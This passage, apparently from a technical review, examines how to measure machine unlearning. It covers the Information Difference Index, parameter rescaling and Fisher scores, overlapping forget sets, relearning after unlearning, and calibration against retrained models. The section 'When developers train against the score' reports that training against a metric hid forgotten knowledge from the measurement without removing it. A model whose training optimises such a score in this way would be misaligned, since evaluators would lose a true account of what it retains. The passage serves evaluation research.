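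Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) show in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* that an edit of this kind need not even harm the classifier. Their method, head distillation, freezes all layers except the last and trains that layer to reproduce the original predictions with the forgotten class removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. If the original network gives an image probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for deer, the target for forgetting cats is 0.80 for dog and 0.20 for deer.

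Removing a class with probability $p$ from the output and renormalizing divides all the other probabilities by $1-p$. For an image of that class, the error vector grows by the same factor. At $p=0.99$, the error vector becomes 100 times as long, and the last layer's contribution to the Fisher trace becomes 10,000 times as large. The efficacy score would fall steeply even though the features had not changed.

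On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, head distillation took 6.2 seconds, compared with 177 to 386 seconds for five published unlearning methods. The edited network misclassified every image of the forgotten class and kept a test accuracy of 95.2%, compared with 95.6% for the retrained network. On a membership test, its result was closer to the retrained network's than the other five methods' results were, but still differed by 8.6 percentage points.

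Jeon and colleagues then froze the features of several unlearned networks and trained new last layers on a random 2% of the original training data, including the forgotten class. Accuracy on test images of that class reached at most 41% with the retrained network's features, but exceeded 82% with the features left by SalUn or by a method that trains on random labels. The right baseline is 41% rather than zero because even a small sample teaches the new layer something about the class.

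Their Information Difference Index (IDI) turns this idea into a score. Let $Z_\ell$ be the features at layer $\ell$, and let $Y$ be 1 for images in the forget set and 0 for the others. The mutual information $I(Z_\ell;Y)$ measures how much the features reveal about $Y$. With $u$, $r$ and $o$ for the unlearned, retrained and original networks,

$$\text{IDI}=\frac{\sum_\ell\left[I(Z^u_\ell;Y)-I(Z^r_\ell;Y)\right]}{\sum_\ell\left[I(Z^o_\ell;Y)-I(Z^r_\ell;Y)\right]}$$

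To estimate the information at a layer, Jeon and colleagues freeze the network up to that layer, then reinitialise the remaining layers and train them to recognise the forget set. They do this only for the later layers, since the early ones hardly differ between the original and retrained networks. An IDI of 1 means that the unlearned network's features contain as much information about the forget set as the original network's, 0 means as much as a retrained network's, and a negative value means less than a retrained network's.

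The table gives results for one deleted CIFAR-10 class. A good method should match the retrained network in every column.

| Network | Test accuracy (%) | Membership attack success (%) | IDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 95.6 | 10.6 | 0 |
| Head distillation | 95.2 | 2.1 | 1.00 |
| SalUn | 95.4 | 0.0 | 0.94 |
| Random labels | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.83 |
| Further training on the retain set | 95.1 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
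| Gradient ascent | 93.1 | 25.4 | 0.33 |
| SCRUB | 95.4 | 19.7 | −0.06 |
| COLA | 95.4 | 12.6 | 0.01 |

COLA, Jeon and colleagues' own method, pulls the features of each retained class into a tight cluster. This leaves no separate place for the forgotten class, so COLA's good IDI is partly a result of its design. An untrained network had an IDI of −1.28, which shows why the target is zero rather than the lowest possible value. Because the index adds signed differences, too much information in one layer can cancel too little in another.

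Jeon and colleagues also tried a membership attack based on gradients. For one deleted CIFAR-100 class, it succeeded on 61.3% of the forgotten images with the original network and 59.1% with the retrained one. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so this attack could not have detected a successful deletion.

Language models can keep information in their features too. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, a linear classifier could still tell forgotten texts from others after unlearning, using the model's internal activations. The two groups of texts may also differ in subject, so this is evidence of retention only to the extent that the same classifier does worse on a model retrained without the forgotten texts.

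### Rescaling the parameters

Two parameter settings can compute the same function and still have different gradients. One example is the network $f(x)=a\,\text{relu}(bx)$, where relu leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. With $(a,b)=(2,3)$ or $(6,1)$, the output is $6x$ for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise. At $x=1$, the derivative of $f$ is $b$ with respect to $a$ and $a$ with respect to $b$, so the squared norm of the gradient is $a^2+b^2$. This is 13 for $(2,3)$ and 37 for $(6,1)$.

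If the label is 5, the error is 1 in both cases, and the efficacy score is 0.077 for $(2,3)$ and 0.027 for $(6,1)$. Changing the parameters from the first pair to the second therefore improves the score almost threefold without changing any prediction. This improvement has no limit. For example, $(600, 0.01)$ gives the same function and a squared gradient of 360,000. The Concept Fisher formula, if applied to the raw values, would also give a shift of 335% for the change from $(2,3)$ to $(6,1)$.

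*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) gives the general form. In a network with ReLU units, dividing a layer's weights and biases by any positive number and multiplying the next layer's weights by the same number leaves the outputs unchanged. Few unlearning methods rescale layers on purpose, but many use weight decay, which penalises large values of $a^2+b^2$. In the example, weight decay would worsen the efficacy score even if the function did not change.

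Weighting the gradient by the inverse Fisher matrix removes the problem. Suppose we describe the same model by new parameters, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the old parameters with respect to the new ones. By the chain rule, a gradient $g$ becomes $J^\top g$ and the Fisher matrix $\mathcal I$ becomes $J^\top\mathcal I J$. If the matrices have inverses, then

$$(J^\top g)^\top(J^\top\mathcal I J)^{-1}(J^\top g)=g^\top\mathcal I^{-1}g$$

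The factors of $J$ cancel, so the weighted score does not depend on how the model is parameterized. *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proves this kind of invariance for a Fisher-based influence measure and notes that the plain size of a network's derivatives is not invariant.

Damping adds $\lambda I$ to the Fisher matrix whatever the parameters are. For the cancellation to survive, the added term would have to change to $\lambda J^\top J$ along with everything else. In the example, take positive inputs with a mean square of 1 and an error of 1 at $x=1$. The damped score is

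$$g^\top(\mathcal I+\lambda I)^{-1}g=\frac{a^2+b^2}{a^2+b^2+\lambda}$$

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, both settings give 1. With $\lambda=100$, they give 0.12 and 0.27, and for very large $\lambda$ the ratio returns to 37 to 13. *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) makes the same point about damping in optimisation. But some damping is unavoidable here, because raising $a$ and lowering $b$ in proportion does not change $f$, so the Fisher matrix has no inverse.

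One remedy is to make the damping proportional to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, as *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (2018) does in its experiments. With a proportion $\epsilon$, the example gives $2/(2+\epsilon)$ for both settings. Proportional damping protects against rescaling individual parameters, but not against new parameters that mix the old ones. An evaluator can also divide the forget set's Fisher trace by that of fresh points in the same model, which cancels the factor $a^2+b^2$ in the example. In a larger network, the cancellation is only partial because different points activate different units.

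### Similar points that remain

Redundant data cause the opposite error, a bad score after a perfect deletion. Suppose 100 identical training points each have the loss $\frac12(w-1)^2$, and the penalty $\frac{0.1}{2}w^2$ pulls $w$ toward 0. Training gives $w=100/100.1$, and each point has an efficacy score of about 1,002,000. Retraining without one copy gives $w=99/99.1$ and lowers that copy's score only to about 982,000. The model still predicts the deleted point almost perfectly, as it should if the deletion request covers only that copy.

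An unlearning method could lower the score to 1 by moving $w$ to 0, but this would also destroy the fit to the 99 remaining copies. An evaluator can avoid rewarding this by comparing the result with a retrained model. If the person wants all copies of the content removed, someone has to find the others before unlearning begins, and no gradient score for the requested copy can show whether any were missed.

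### Forget sets whose points overlap

Single-point scores also do not add up to the effect of removing the points together, as the earlier example of two identical points showed. The corrected estimates of Rubinstein and Hopkins are still sums over single points, and their theorem bounds the gap between such a sum and a calculation that removes all the points' curvature at once. The bound grows with the square of the number of points removed and requires little overlap between them. For the two identical points, the theorem covers removing at most 0.55 points, so it does not cover deleting both.

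Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of points instead. With $u_F=H^{-1}\sum_{z\in F}\nabla\ell_z$ and $H_t$ for the Hessian of the loss on a test point $t$, they estimate the change in that loss as

$$\frac1n\nabla\ell_t^\top u_F+\frac1{2n^2}u_F^\top H_t\,u_F$$

The second term is positive when removing two points pushes the model in directions that affect the test loss similarly. In logistic regression, two similar inputs reinforce each other if they have the same label and partly cancel if they don't. In six experiments on models from logistic regression to a small ResNet, the estimate tracked the effect of retraining substantially better than the plain sum did.

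But $u_F$ is a sum of individual shifts, computed with curvature that includes the points to be removed. For the two identical points, the plain sum predicts that deleting both will raise the loss on one of them by 0.0022. The interaction term raises this prediction to 0.0032, but the true rise is 0.50.

Opposing effects can also cancel, as they do in averaged gradients. If removing one point would raise a test loss by 5 and removing another would lower it by 5, their total influence is zero. A method that deleted only one of them would leave the model far from the target. *Groups Don't Move as One* therefore measures how much the members of a group differ, and finds that the plain sum of their influences tends to be less accurate when they differ more. It measures accuracy against the proximal Bregman response, so the result does not show that the same pattern holds for retraining.

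### How quickly the point comes back

A gradient describes the loss at one setting of the parameters, but how quickly a model relearns a forgotten point depends on the path that further training takes. For example, two models with one parameter each can both have a gradient norm of 1 on the forgotten point. The first has a curvature of 10 and is 0.1 away from the minimum, while the second has a curvature of 0.1 and is 10 away. With a step size of 0.1, the first model relearns the point in one step, and the second takes 69 steps to cover half the distance.

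*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) derives a similar rule for a language model's internal activations, using a linear approximation of training. The number of steps it takes to relearn along a direction is inversely proportional to the variance of the activations in that direction. Relearning can therefore quickly undo unlearning that changes only the dominant directions, where the variance is highest.

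Models with the same forgetting score can differ in how quickly they recover the knowledge. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tested models that several methods had brought to about 40% accuracy on hazardous knowledge, and short fine-tuning restored that knowledge faster in some than in others. The paper describes its own method as delaying recovery, not preventing it.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* measured Fisher values and activations alongside recovery. It applied gradient ascent to the language model Yi-6B for 100 successive deletion requests. At the lowest of three learning rates, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 16.8%, and one round of fine-tuning on the forgotten texts restored it to 80.8%. At the highest rate, it fell to 0% and returned only to 2.1%. Changes in the Fisher values and activations were small or temporary when accuracy recovered easily, and large and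 lasting when it did not. However, the model that failed to recover had also lost its accuracy on the retained data, scoring 0% after unlearning and 1.8% after fine-tuning. The comparison therefore shows that the measures distinguished hidden knowledge from a ruined model, but not that they can distinguish retained influence from removed influence.

The same paper reports one case in which a working model did not recover much. Its accuracy on the forget set had fallen to 37.8%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 46.9%. But this fine-tuning used retained texts, whereas in the main experiments even a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

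Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, treat slow recovery as the goal. They measure it by adding up the excess loss on the forget set during relearning. For convex losses, they prove that this total is at most the initial excess loss times the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Their method raises the loss and adds noise to increase this upper limit, but a higher limit does not guarantee a longer delay. The longest delay is also the wrong target if the aim is to match retraining, because a network retrained without one handwritten 3 may already label it correctly and need no relearning.

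*UNO* (2025) fine-tuned unlearned image generators and a retrained control on 20 examples of the forgotten content, then measured how often that content reappeared. The unlearned models all regained less of it than the retrained model on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. Each result comes from a single run with 128 generated images per measurement, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

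### When developers train against the score

A score that predicts recovery can stop predicting it once an unlearning method optimizes the score. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measure, Don't Optimize* with a score called J-Access. It uses the derivatives of a language model's later activations with respect to earlier ones to translate activations in the middle of the model into words. It then counts how often a forgotten name is among the top ten words even though the model does not output it. Like the IDI, J-Access runs from 0 for a retrained model to 1 for the original.

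The median score of 398 published unlearned models was 0.69. Song and colleagues fine-tuned a sample of these models on data about some of the forgotten people and tested them on others. They subtracted a retrained model's recovery after the same fine-tuning from each model's recovery, so that newly learned facts would not count. Models with higher scores recovered more (rank correlation 0.35) and in fewer steps (−0.70). The score was barely better than chance at predicting which individual facts would return.

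They then added a penalty on J-Access to the unlearning objective. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after fine-tuning rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. The method had hidden the knowledge from the measurement without removing it. A penalty on the gradient norm would risk the same failure, since rescaling or a new output layer can change the norm much more easily than forgetting can.

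### What a calibration against retrained models needs

Defenders of gradient scores can reply that a score need not be accurate after every possible edit to the model. A developer choosing between similar methods, or between learning rates for one method, only needs the score to rank the options correctly, and can check that ranking against a few retrained models. Song and colleagues' results give this some support. The correlation between J-Access and recovery was positive within each of the eight methods they studied, and averaged 0.45.

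A calibrated score should place each unlearned model between the retrained and original ones. Scores for single images vary so widely that logarithms are safer than raw values:

$$c=\frac{\log s_u-\log s_r}{\log s_o-\log s_r}$$

Here $s_u$, $s_r$ and $s_o$ are the scores of the unlearned, retrained and original models. Suppose the original model scores $10^6$ and the retrained model $10^2$. A method that reaches $10^3$ gets 0.25, while one that reaches 1 gets −0.5. The second method has the lower raw score, but its result is further from 0, the value the retrained model would get.

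The calibration needs several things:

- Retrained models from several random seeds. If their scores typically vary by half a power of ten, the average of five is still uncertain by about 0.22 powers of ten. If the retrained and original models' scores overlap, the score cannot measure forgetting at all.
- Forget sets of the same kind and size as the real requests. In Jeon and colleagues' tests with a deleted class, gradient ascent had a better IDI than further training on the retain set (0.33 against 0.67). With 5,000 random images, it had a much worse one (0.92 against −0.07).
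- The same architecture and training data. SCRUB's IDI was −0.06 on CIFAR-10 but 0.52 on ImageNet.
- Models with known faults. The score should place a network with only a new output layer near the original, give a rescaled copy the same value as before and put a wrecked network beyond the retrained one.
- The same relearning test for unlearned and retrained models, with fine-tuning data that include part of the forget set.
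- Unlearning methods that played no part in choosing the score and did not train against it.

These requirements use up part of the compute that the score saves. Retraining five models is worthwhile if a developer will compare many methods or settings on the same kind of request, but not for checking a single deletion, which one retraining would carry out exactly. The planted-noise test avoids this retraining, but it works only for data that already contained the noise. Developers of the largest language models can usually calibrate only on smaller ones, and SCRUB's result changed between two image datasets, which is a reason to doubt that such a calibration would carry over.
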